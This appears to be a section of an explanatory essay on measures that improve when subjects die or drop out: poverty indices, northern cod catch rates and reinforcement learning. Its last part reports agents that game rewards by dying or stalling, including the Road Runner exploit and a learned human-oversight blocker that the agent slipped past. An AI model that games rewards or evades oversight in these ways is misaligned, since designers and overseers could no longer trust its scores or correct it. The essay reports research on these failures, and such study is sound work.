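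To include the dead in a poverty measure, Kanbur and Mukherjee assign them a fictitious income, which must rise with what each person earned while alive. For someone who always earned the same amount, it can't exceed that amount, and for someone who was never poor, it must stay above the poverty line. A poor person's death leaves measured poverty unchanged if the fictitious income equals their past income. If it is lower, the death raises any FGT measure that accounts for how far incomes fall below the poverty line.

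In one of Kanbur and Mukherjee's examples, 20% of the first population are poor and live to 50, while 15% of the second are poor and live to 30. The poor have incomes at the poverty line while alive and a fictitious income of zero after death. With the full lifespan, L, set at 100 years, the average gap is 20% × 50/100 = 10% in the first population and 15% × 70/100 = 10.5% in the second, so the second ranks as poorer even though a smaller share of its people are poor. The order would flip if L were above 110, and Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that changing L from 80 to 70 could alter real rankings.

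### Missing people and the deprivation of dying early

Measured poverty falls as the survival chances of the poor worsen. Kanbur and Mukherjee call this the mortality paradox. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) separates two corrections that a fictitious income can combine.

One correction counts the missing poor. It adds back the people who would be alive if everyone survived as well as the rich do, and assigns them their past incomes. The other correction treats early death as a deprivation in itself. It assigns every missing person, rich or poor, the welfare-neutral income, at which someone would be indifferent between living on and being dead.

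The argument for this income is that assigning an income to the dead scores their deaths the same as survival on that income, which makes sense only if the two outcomes are equally bad. That is true only at the welfare-neutral income. Suppose an epidemic kills many people and the statistician instead assigns each of them half the poverty line. Measured poverty is then the same as if they had survived on that income, although they would have much preferred to survive.

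To estimate it, Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a year of life at income y has a value of 5 × y^0.2 − 15.5, and that death has a value of zero. The two are equal at about €284 a year, when the poverty line was €10,236. They applied both corrections to Belgians aged 60 and over in 2006, using life expectancy by education to estimate life expectancy by income:

| Share counted as poor, ages 60 and over | Standard rate | Missing people at past income | Missing people at €284 |
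|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 20.8% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| Flanders (north) | 20.2% | 21.1% | 27.5% |
| Wallonia (south) | 20.4% | 21.3% | 30.6% |
| Walloon men | 18.9% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Walloon women | 21.6% | 22.3% | 29.4% |

Counting the missing poor raises the Belgian rate by just 0.9 points, and only if the poverty line is held fixed. The line was 60% of the median income, so adding people with lower incomes lowers both the median and the line. When the line is recalculated, the rate is 20.5%, slightly below the standard figure.

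Treating early death as a deprivation adds another 7.3 points and makes Walloon men poorer than Walloon women. But all of those 7.3 points come from people who were above the poverty line while alive. The missing poor already counted as poor at their past incomes, so lowering their incomes to €284 doesn't change the headcount, though it does change measures of how far people fall below the poverty line. The average gap rises from 4.4% with past incomes to 13.9% with the welfare-neutral income.

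Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, repeated the exercise for 11 European countries with 2007 data. By the standard rate, old-age poverty was higher in Portugal (24.9%) than in Estonia (24.5%). If people who died early are counted at their past incomes, the order reverses, to 26.2% in Estonia and 25.5% in Portugal. With the welfare-neutral income, the rates are 38.5% in Estonia and 27.8% in Portugal. At age 60, Estonian men in the lowest income group could expect to live another 11.7 years and those in the highest 21.6 years, while the gap in Portugal was about two years.

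The Czech Republic had the lowest standard poverty rate of the 11 countries, at 5.5%. With the welfare-neutral income, its rate is 19.0%, higher than in Sweden, Poland or Denmark. Counting missing men at their past incomes raises the rate for Czech men from 2.6% to 3.1%, and using the welfare-neutral income instead raises it to 24.3%. About 21 of those 24 points are therefore missing men who weren't poor when alive. It seems misleading to call that a poverty rate, even if early death is a serious deprivation.

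These estimates also compare each income group's mortality with that of the richest people of the same sex in the same country. If rich and poor die equally young, nobody is counted as missing and the correction is zero.

Still, the choice of measure could affect policy even if no government wants poor people to die. Lefebvre and colleagues imagine a government that can either give money to the elderly poor or offer free health care to people on low incomes. The money would lower the standard poverty rate, while the health care would raise it because more poor people would live long enough to be counted.

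### Would the missing have made others poorer?

These corrections assume that adding the dead back leaves everyone else's income unchanged. But if those people had lived, they would have worked, saved and drawn pensions, which might have changed wages enough to cancel the correction. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2019), in *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy*, tested this objection with an overlapping-generations (OLG) model, in which workers and retirees live at the same time and one generation's savings become the next generation's capital. In the model, less productive people earn less and die younger. They gave everyone the survival chances of the richest group to see how poverty would change.

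More workers would share the same machines and buildings, which would lower wages. In the version for France, wages vary with capital per unit of labour raised to the power 0.3, so 10% more labour with the same capital would cut wages by about 3%. Most of the added people would also be poor and save little, which would slow the growth of capital. But people who expect to live longer save more for old age, which raises capital and wages. If this effect were strong enough, adding the dead back could lower poverty, so theory alone can't settle the objection.

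Adding the poor people who died back into the figures for France between 1820 and 2010 slightly lowers income per head. With a poverty line of $1 a day, the poverty rate would have been about 3 percentage points higher in the early nineteenth century. The difference almost disappears in the twentieth century, when few French people lived on so little. With a line at 60% of the median income, the poverty rate among people over 50 would have been more than 5 percentage points higher in some periods.

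So the correction still holds, at least in this model. But Lefèbvre and colleagues chose the model's productivity figures for each period to match historical output and poverty. Most of the model's growth comes from productivity, which the missing people don't affect, so it's not surprising that adding them changes incomes so little. The model also assumes that rich and poor people have the same number of children.

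Even if deaths raised wages substantially, this would only change the size of the correction, because part of the fall in poverty would be a real gain for the survivors. In the village, the poverty rate fell by almost 8 points even though wages didn't change.

### Adding years lost to years in poverty

In *Too Young to Die*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) instead add the years people spend in poverty to the years they lose by dying early, which avoids estimating what the dead would have earned. They believe a society's deprivation shouldn't depend on whether the people who died young would have been poor.

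They first show why averaging a poverty rate with a death rate doesn't work. Take four people, two of them poor. Half the living are poor and nobody is dead, so the average of the two rates is 25%. If one poor person dies, a third of the living are poor and a quarter of the group is dead, so the average rises to 29%. If the other poor person dies too, nobody living is poor and half the group is dead, so the average falls back to 25%. The second death improves the score because the two rates have different denominators, whereas the hospital composite of death and readmission uses the same patients for both.

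Their inherited deprivation index uses a single denominator:

ID = (p + γd) ÷ (f + p + d).

Here p is the number of living people who are poor, f is the number of living people who aren't, and d is the number of people who died before a threshold age and would still be below it today. The weight γ is how much a lost year counts compared with a year in poverty. If the 10 villagers who died were below the threshold age, the index is (20 + 10γ) ÷ 100. The deaths leave it at 30% if γ is 1 and raise it to 40% if γ is 2.

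This index needs decades of death records and responds slowly. Rwanda's index still counts children who died in the 1994 genocide. Baland and colleagues therefore prefer a second index, generated deprivation, which assigns all the years lost to the year of the death. With a threshold of 50, someone who dies at 20 adds about 30 lost years at once.

They calculated it for 113 low- and middle-income countries, with γ at 1 and a poverty line of $1.90 a day. In 2015, 703 million people were poor and 402 million years of life were lost to deaths before age 50. The index was (703 + 402) ÷ (6,010 + 402), or 17.2%, while the headcount ratio was 11.7%. Early death's share of total deprivation rose from 27% in 1990 to 36% in 2015 because poverty fell faster than early mortality.

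In 1993, Gabon had the 19th-lowest poverty rate and Morocco the 21st-lowest. When the ranking also counts years of life lost to early death, Gabon drops to 38th and Morocco to 32nd. Azerbaijan, where extreme poverty had almost disappeared, drops 26 places in the 2010 ranking.

In Botswana, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years as HIV spread. The combined index was about the same in 2001 as in 1990. These figures don't show that poverty fell because poor people were dying. Lefèbvre and colleagues cite research in which people with more schooling were more exposed to AIDS, and if that was true in Botswana, the deaths may not explain the fall in poverty.

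### What someone has to decide

All these repairs require someone to decide how bad an early death is compared with poverty. The standard headcount ratio also contains such a decision, though few people notice it, because leaving people out of an average has the same effect as giving them the average score of everyone who remains. Leaving out the village's 10 dead in effect counts each of them as 22.2% of a poor person.

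The indexes also need an age below which a death counts as early. Baland and colleagues chose 50 as a cautious threshold. With a threshold of 80, early death would account for more than 60% of total deprivation in 2015. People who die above the threshold drop out of the indexes altogether, so the mortality paradox remains for everyone over 50. If the 10 poor villagers were all 60 when they died, inherited deprivation would fall from 30% to 22.2%, exactly like the headcount ratio.

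In choosing the weight γ, Baland and colleagues argue that a lost year is at least as bad as a year in poverty, since very few poor people choose to end their lives. People also stay alive for the sake of others, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. Baland, Cassan and Decerf later applied an index called poverty-adjusted life expectancy to cases where poverty and mortality give opposite rankings. The assumption that poverty is no worse than death is enough to rank about a third of these cases clearly, and the rest require a specific weight.

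Setting the welfare-neutral income involves the same judgement, though less visibly, much like assigning a value to death for a learning agent. For the European estimates, Lefèbvre and colleagues derived this income from each country's average income and from research on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The results range from €53 a year in Poland to €626 in Norway.

For a headcount, the exact amount doesn't matter as long as it is below the poverty line. If it were above the line, the method would imply that poor people were better off dead. The village's 10 dead would then count as not poor, and the poverty rate would fall to 20%.

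## Rising catch rates before the collapse of the northern cod

Catch rates in a fishery can mislead in a similar way to the village's poverty rate, which fell because the poor people who died dropped out of the average. Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so managers have often judged how many remain by how quickly boats catch them. But boats stop visiting places where the fish have disappeared, and those places drop out of the figures. Off Newfoundland and Labrador, trawlers' catch rates rose while the northern cod, which had supported one of the world's largest fisheries, was collapsing.

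### How catch rates hide a shrinking stock

Catch per unit of effort (CPUE) is the catch divided by the fishing it took, for example tonnes of cod per hour of trawling. It is among the most widely available figures in fisheries science because it can be calculated from fleets' records of their catches and hours, without a research ship. Scientists use it to estimate changes in fish numbers on the reasoning that, if boats fished at random, a sea with half as many fish would yield half as many per hour.

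A more general formula is

CPUE = q × N^b,

where N is the size of the stock and q is a constant that reflects how easily the gear catches fish. If b is 1, the catch rate tracks the stock exactly. If b is between 0 and 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. With b at 0.2, losing 90% of the stock multiplies the catch rate by 0.1^0.2, or 0.63, so it falls by only 37%.

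| Value of b | Change in catch rate when the stock falls by 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | −90% |
| 0.5 | −68% |
| 0.2 | −37% |
| 0 | 0% |
| −0.2 | +58% |

Managers who assumed that the stock had shrunk by the same 37% as the catch rate would think that 63% of it remained. If they set the quota at 10% of that estimate, the fleet would take 63% of the fish actually left.

The value of b depends partly on how the fish spread out. Boats that fish only where cod gather have a catch rate that follows the local density, N/A, where N is the size of the stock and A is the area it occupies. If A stays the same as the stock shrinks, b is 1. If the remaining fish draw together, density falls proportionally less than the stock, and b is below 1. If b is 0.2, for example, a 90% fall in the stock comes with an 84% fall in the area. If the area shrinks proportionally faster than the stock, b is negative, and the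 catch rate rises as the stock falls, making the decline look like an improvement.

Under ordinary hyperstability, the catch rate still rises and falls with the stock. Richardson, Palmer and Smith (2014), in *The influence of forage fish abundance on the aggregation*, point out that a rising catch rate should therefore mean the stock has grown at least as much. A rise is thus especially reassuring to people who know about hyperstability. Anyone who assumed a fixed b of 0.2 would read a 10% rise in the catch rate as a 61% increase in the stock. The inference fails if fish start crowding together for some other reason, as some researchers think the northern cod did.

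Catch rates pass the dead-man test if people apply it only to an extinct stock, since boats can't catch fish that don't exist. As with the load balancer, the danger comes before death, when catch rates can stay high because the fleet knows where to find the few dense shoals that remain. Skippers raise the catch rate just by being good at finding fish, without chasing a target as people usually imagine when they think of Goodhart's law.

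### From record catches to the moratorium

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign fleets took most of the catch in those years. The stock declined through the 1970s and partly recovered in the 1980s, when Canadians did most of the fishing.

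The 1988 quota was 266,000 tonnes, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*, a summary of a news report. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) estimate that this unusually unproductive stock can sustain a yearly harvest of about 10% of its weight. Sustaining that quota would therefore have required about 2.7 million tonnes of cod. In simulations, the stock weighed 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes before the huge catches of the 1960s, so the quota was sustainable only if the cod had almost fully recovered.

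Scientists estimated the stock by combining records of past catches with indices of abundance, including commercial catch rates. Richardson and colleagues say this led to overestimates of the stock and to quotas far above sustainable levels.

The government also had its own measurements. From 1978, research ships trawled at randomly chosen positions within bands of depth, including places that the fleet had stopped visiting. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted these survey tows by the weight of cod they brought up:

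| Cod per tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Waters with a moderate number of cod had almost disappeared, while the densest patches were as common as before. If tows in low-, moderate- and high-density waters averaged 20, 200 and 1,000 kg, the survey's overall average would have roughly halved, from 74 to 38 kg, while a skipper who could find the dense patches would have caught 1,000 kg per tow in both years. After 1992 the dense patches disappeared as well.

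The survey could be hard to interpret. In the same example, the densest 1.5% of tows in 1992 would have supplied 39% of the survey average, so a few lucky tows could have hidden much of the decline.

George Rose and David Kulka described a more extreme kind of crowding in "Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries" (1999). Rose and colleagues later reported that about 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south of the stock's range in the early 1990s, at four times the densities of the 1980s. Trawlers followed the fish and caught a lot per hour, because an hour's catch depends on how many cod are near the net. If a stock halves but crowds into an eighth of its former area, its density is four times as high.

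Other evidence was also misleading. An assessment in 1991 found that the stock had been roughly stable since 1985, whereas a later model by Ransom Myers and Noel Cadigan estimated a fall of about 75% by 1991. In *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, Winters and Brattey (1998) note that both calculations used the autumn research survey. The later model could fit the survey only if the research trawls had become three times as effective between 1987 and 1991, although the gear hadn't changed. That assumption is a weakness in the model, because crowding makes a random survey more erratic but shouldn't by itself triple the average.

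The collapse became clear in the autumn survey of 1991. Canada closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The stock kept falling, and from 2003 to 2005 the survey's estimate of the weight of cod offshore averaged less than 2% of its 1980s level, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod* (2006).

### Overfishing alone, or cold water as well

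Hutchings concluded that overfishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. On this view, the centre of the stock shifted south because fleets wiped out the northern groups first and then worked their way down the coast, not because the cod moved.

Rose and colleagues agree that decades of overfishing came first, but they argue that the cod also moved south. Water temperatures in the late 1980s and early 1990s were close to the lowest ever recorded there, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had declined and retreated south. The distribution of cod changed even in places without a fishery, and densities in the south rose sharply. Fishing alone should have changed the distribution only where boats fished, without increasing densities in the south.

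They also found that cod caught in the south in the early 1990s resembled northern cod. The fish had more vertebrae than southern cod normally do, produced as much natural antifreeze as northern cod, and were small for their age. Cold water can slow growth anywhere, so their small size is weak evidence that the fish had moved south. The sharp increase in southern densities is harder to explain by local overfishing, which removes fish from the north without adding any to the south.

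Catch rates were misleading on either account. If Hutchings is right, they held up because the fleet kept finding a small, steady number of dense patches while the waters between them emptied. If Rose and colleagues are right, catch rates rose because cold and hunger packed the remaining cod together, not because fish were lost. The crowding also made the cod easier to catch, which sped up the decline.

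Winters and Brattey argue that the stock was stable until the early 1990s, rather than in a long decline that managers overlooked, and that the offshore cod then either died suddenly of natural causes or began to spend the winter near the coast. Part of their evidence is that catch rates in inshore cod traps rose between 1986 and 1991. Traps stay in fixed places, so fishers can't use them to chase the last shoals, which makes their catch rates more reliable than those of trawlers. But traps can catch only cod that come inshore, and catch rates in inshore gillnets dropped steeply in 1991, a year of extreme coastal ice. If Winters and Brattey are right, catch rates in the 1980s were accurate but did not predict the collapse.

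The government's current model gives some support to the view that the collapse was sudden. In it, the spawning stock recovers through the 1980s and then plunges, while deaths from causes other than fishing peak around 1992 to 1994 at a rate that would leave only 8% of adult cod alive after a year. However, this evidence isn't fully independent. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the model in which scientists had built in a spike in natural deaths for 1991 to 1994. In the current model, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. The most likely explanation is that heavy fishing left the stock unable to withstand a few very bad years.

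### How assessments use catch rates now

The 2026 assessment model does not use commercial catch rates. It uses the weight and ages of landed fish to account for how many fish people have removed, and research surveys and other monitoring to track how many remain. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Proceedings of the Northern Cod Framework Review Meeting* (2016), scientists at a 2015 review agreed that logbooks from small inshore boats don't provide an estimate of stock size. They left open whether catch rates might be useful in future.

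The same review discussed a telephone survey in which many fishers said that cod became more abundant almost every year and that their catches were better than in the 1980s. These answers contradicted every other source of data. The fishers may have been describing their own catches accurately, since a boat can catch plenty of cod even when the stock is small.

The model still uses one kind of catch rate, which comes from the Sentinel survey. Fishers in the survey have set nets at selected inshore sites since 1995 to collect data for scientists. The model allows the relationship between these catch rates and the size of the stock to vary over time, because the share of cod that come inshore may change.

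Leaving commercial catch rates out of a stock assessment can be unpopular. Richardson and colleagues studied a separate cod stock in the Gulf of Maine, where a small fish called the sand lance became abundant after 2006 and drew cod onto an underwater plateau. One square of 260 square kilometres, about 0.5% of the stock's area, supplied 12% of the catch in 2005 and 45% in 2010. Catch rates rose too. When a 2011 assessment found the stock overfished, critics objected that fishing had become easier and that the scientists had left catch rates out. The scientists had good reason to exclude them, because nearly half of the catch was coming from one small area.

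### The stock and the fishery in 2026

Canada lifted the northern cod moratorium in 2024. The commercial quota rose from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, and to 59,000 tonnes in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the total harvest rate at 12% and describes the stock as healthy for the first time since 1992.

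The 2026 assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (95% confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000), up from 338,000 tonnes two years earlier. It gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", which begins at 80% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) estimates that recreational and foreign fishing will bring the total catch above 65,000 tonnes. If about 64,000 tonnes are caught each year, the assessment gives a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now.

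Part of the improvement comes from a change in the benchmarks. In *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, Regular, Skanes and colleagues (2025) report that the old and new models both put the 2021 spawning stock at about 400,000 tonnes. That was 52% of the old limit, below which a stock is classed as critically depleted, but 116% of the new one. In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), Oceana Canada argues that the "healthy" label doesn't reflect a meaningful increase in cod. The estimated spawning stock has grown by 60% in two years, so that claim goes too far, but even the current stock would probably fall below the old limit.

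Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the amount of cod justifies. Its scientists recalculate the benchmarks for judging status using recent figures for how fast cod grow, mature and die. If cod become less productive, the benchmark can fall, which can make the same number of fish look healthier. Northern cod have become lighter for their age since 2015.

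## Learning agents that score best by dying early

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It may learn to end its own run because that scores better than doing the task. The agent being scored is then also the one harmed, unlike in the cases from medicine, economics and fisheries.

### What the end of an episode is worth

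*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the basic terms. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent is trained to maximize its return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as plays of a game, that each end in a terminal state. To teach a robot to leave a maze quickly, designers often give it a reward of −1 for every step until it escapes.

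The agent receives no rewards after an episode ends, so the return counts everything from then on as zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) represents this as an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves, and where every reward is zero. That zero sets the value of death relative to staying alive. A designer who subtracts 1 per step to encourage speed has therefore, perhaps without noticing, made each step of walking score worse than being dead.

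Suppose an agent gets −1 for each step and +10 for reaching a goal 15 steps away, and a pit lies 2 steps away. Both the goal and the pit end the episode. Reaching the goal returns 10 − 15 = −5 and falling into the pit returns −2, so the agent scores best by falling into the pit. The learning works correctly, but the reward fails the dead-man test because a dead agent gets 0 per step and a living one gets −1.

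If the designer adds a constant c to every step's reward, the goal returns −5 + 15c and the pit returns −2 + 2c. The goal becomes the better choice once c exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23. If c exceeds 1, each step's total reward is positive, and an agent with no time limit does best by never finishing.

| Reward per step | Return from the goal | Return from the pit | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
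| −1 | −5 | −2 | Fall into the pit |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Reach the goal |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Reach the goal |
| +0.5 | 17.5 | 1 | Wander forever |

The constant matters because the agent collects it more often in a longer episode. It would make no difference if the agent returned to the start after each goal or fall and carried on forever. Repeated trips to the goal would average −1/3 per step and repeated falls would average −1. Adding c would raise both averages by c, so reaching the goal would still score higher. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Reward Centering* that shifting every reward by a constant leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged in a task that never ends, but can turn an episodic task into a different one.

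The effect also appears when the agent can't fully control its movements. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describe a robot on a small grid with two exits, one with a reward of +1 and one with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. If the penalty per step is 0.04, the robot's best plan is to take a cautious route to the good exit. If the penalty is more than about 1.63, the best plan from the starting square is to head for the bad exit, because it is nearer. If each step earns a positive reward, the robot should avoid both exits.

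### Death for an idealised agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the problem in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts its future by considering every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to simpler ones. Some of those programs stop producing predictions, and no general method can identify them in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1.

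Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the model of the environment and the sum covers every observation and reward e that could follow the history h and the action a. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at that step. Death here means that no further observation arrives. The agent needs an observation to choose its next action, so it never acts again.

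Martin and colleagues prove that death in this sense has the same value as a permanent state with zero reward. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. It avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but takes a fatal action whenever one is available if they are all negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

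AIXI has to learn about its environment, but no agent can observe its own death, so surviving can make it overconfident. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and at first gives equal weight to that environment and to an otherwise identical safe one. Surviving a step is more likely in the safe environment, so each survival shifts weight towards it. After 50 steps the odds on the risky environment have fallen by a factor of 0.9^50, and the agent gives it a probability of about 0.5%, though the real danger is still 10% per step. As with the waters that trawlers stopped visiting, the worst outcomes never enter the data. An agent that always stays away from the danger doesn't become overconfident in this way, because its observations are equally likely in both environments.

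Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability represents death, and they think it could just as naturally represent ignorance about what happens next. In one of their examples, the interpretation determines which action is better. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends everything before the agent receives the reward. The first reward is weighted 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 for every step it can't predict, always taking the risky action is worth 4/3.

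The same pessimistic rule would stop an agent with negative rewards from seeking death, since the agent would expect death to bring the worst of those rewards forever. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. But their alternative shows that the suicidal behaviour comes from valuing death at zero, rather than from intelligence or from negative rewards alone.

### Termination and survival bias in imitation learning

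Researchers have seen the same problem in trained agents, including some for which nobody wrote a reward by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second neural network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent should learn to act like the expert.

Two reward formulas are common: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log(D), which is always negative. Both favour expert-like actions, but the first can also lead the agent to prolong the episode to collect positive rewards, and the second can lead it to end the episode to escape negative ones. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these problems survival bias and termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

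These biases can shape an agent's behavior even when the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every action. The agent then receives the same reward at every step, either +0.69 or −0.69, whatever it does. Kostrikov and colleagues tried the positive version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and did better than an agent trained to copy them directly. Jena and colleagues tried the negative version in an empty room where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, and the agent reached it every time. In both experiments the score looked like evidence of imitation, although the agent had no demonstrations to learn from.

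Survival bias is most obviously harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong move and a right one. If a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, the loop yields a total of 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times R. So the agent scores best by hovering next to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues found a similar failure with a simulated robot arm that was supposed to reach a block as fast as possible. With the positive formula and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely.

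*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes two versions of a tiny environment in which the agent can either continue or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first version and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending early will do badly in the first and well in the second, so testing on both reveals a bias that could be mistaken for skill if only one were used.

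### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero. They add a marker to the state to show that the episode is over, and train the discriminator on states from both before and after the end. Being finished then earns a high reward if experts usually finish early and a low one if they keep going. With this change and a more efficient training method, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

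The repair has trouble when an episode can end in several ways, because the marker is the same for all of them. Jena and colleagues tested it in five small grid worlds. In the first two, only success ends the episode. In the others, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, by opening two doors in the wrong order, or by touching lava. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs for each method:

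| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Four doors, one correct | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With four doors, the agent with a learned end reward succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as picking a door at random would. The expert's episodes also ended with an open door, and once an episode is over, the discriminator can't distinguish episodes by which door the agent opened.

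The last row shows Jena and colleagues' recommended alternative, log(D) − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. It did best, although with four doors it beat the negative formula by only two or three runs out of 60. All five tasks reward finishing, so they don't show how the formula performs when the aim is to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents trained with it on survival tasks often learn to end the episode instead of improving. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's actions from an expert's, so nearly all the rewards are negative.

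### The Road Runner agent that replayed the first level

The best-known example of an agent that dies for points comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found, in which the agent learns to get itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1. It then has to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

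The agent benefits from what happens after it dies, so the zero value of termination doesn't explain this behavior. The exploit works only while the agent is bad at Level 2, and Saunders and colleagues say a human player would never get stuck in it.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on Level 1 of Road Runner. For 4.5 hours a person watched the agent play and blocked any move about to get it killed, and a neural network then learned to imitate those decisions. Deaths were rare at first. After about 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, and the network didn't block it, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the 0.005 per frame of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the network,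 which cut the average rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Some of the deaths before retraining were ordinary failures, since they came in bursts that coincided with lower scores.

Another repair is to hide the end of the episode from the agent, but this would not remove the exploit in Road Runner. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) hid it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* because the end signal can reveal how to play. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, giving an agent 1 point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, an agent values death by the rewards that follow it. Their agents were rewarded for reaching situations they couldn't yet predict, and they avoided dying because it sent them back to the familiar start of the game. In Road Runner, a stretch of easy points follows death, so an agent would still gain by dying.

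### Why a large death penalty can fail

A more direct fix is to give each way of ending an episode an explicit value, such as a penalty for the pit. In the worked example, any penalty above 3 makes the goal the better choice, but that threshold depends on the layout. If the goal were 30 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 18, so a designer who doesn't know the layout in advance may be tempted to set a very large penalty.

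A large penalty for falling into the pit can make an agent useless. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10, steps are free, and one in ten attempts ends in the pit. An attempt then returns 9 minus a tenth of the penalty on average. If the penalty is above 90, that average is negative, and the agent scores best by never moving.

Even a penalty of the right size may not work, because the agent has to retain what it learned from it. Saunders and colleagues tested penalties larger than the best return their agents ever achieved, by 46 points in the table-tennis game Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The agents still kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

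They traced the failures in Pong, where they counted moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted this about 12 times per 1,000 episodes while it continued to learn. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 3 per 1,000, and when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, it fell to zero. During training, the probability of a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and 30%. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. An agent that avoids a disaster no longer experiences how bad it is, so it eventually forgets and tries again.

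Some training methods rule out large penalties. For the game Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a method that converts every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a single catastrophe could never exceed what the agent might gain afterwards.

### Coding agents that stop the tests

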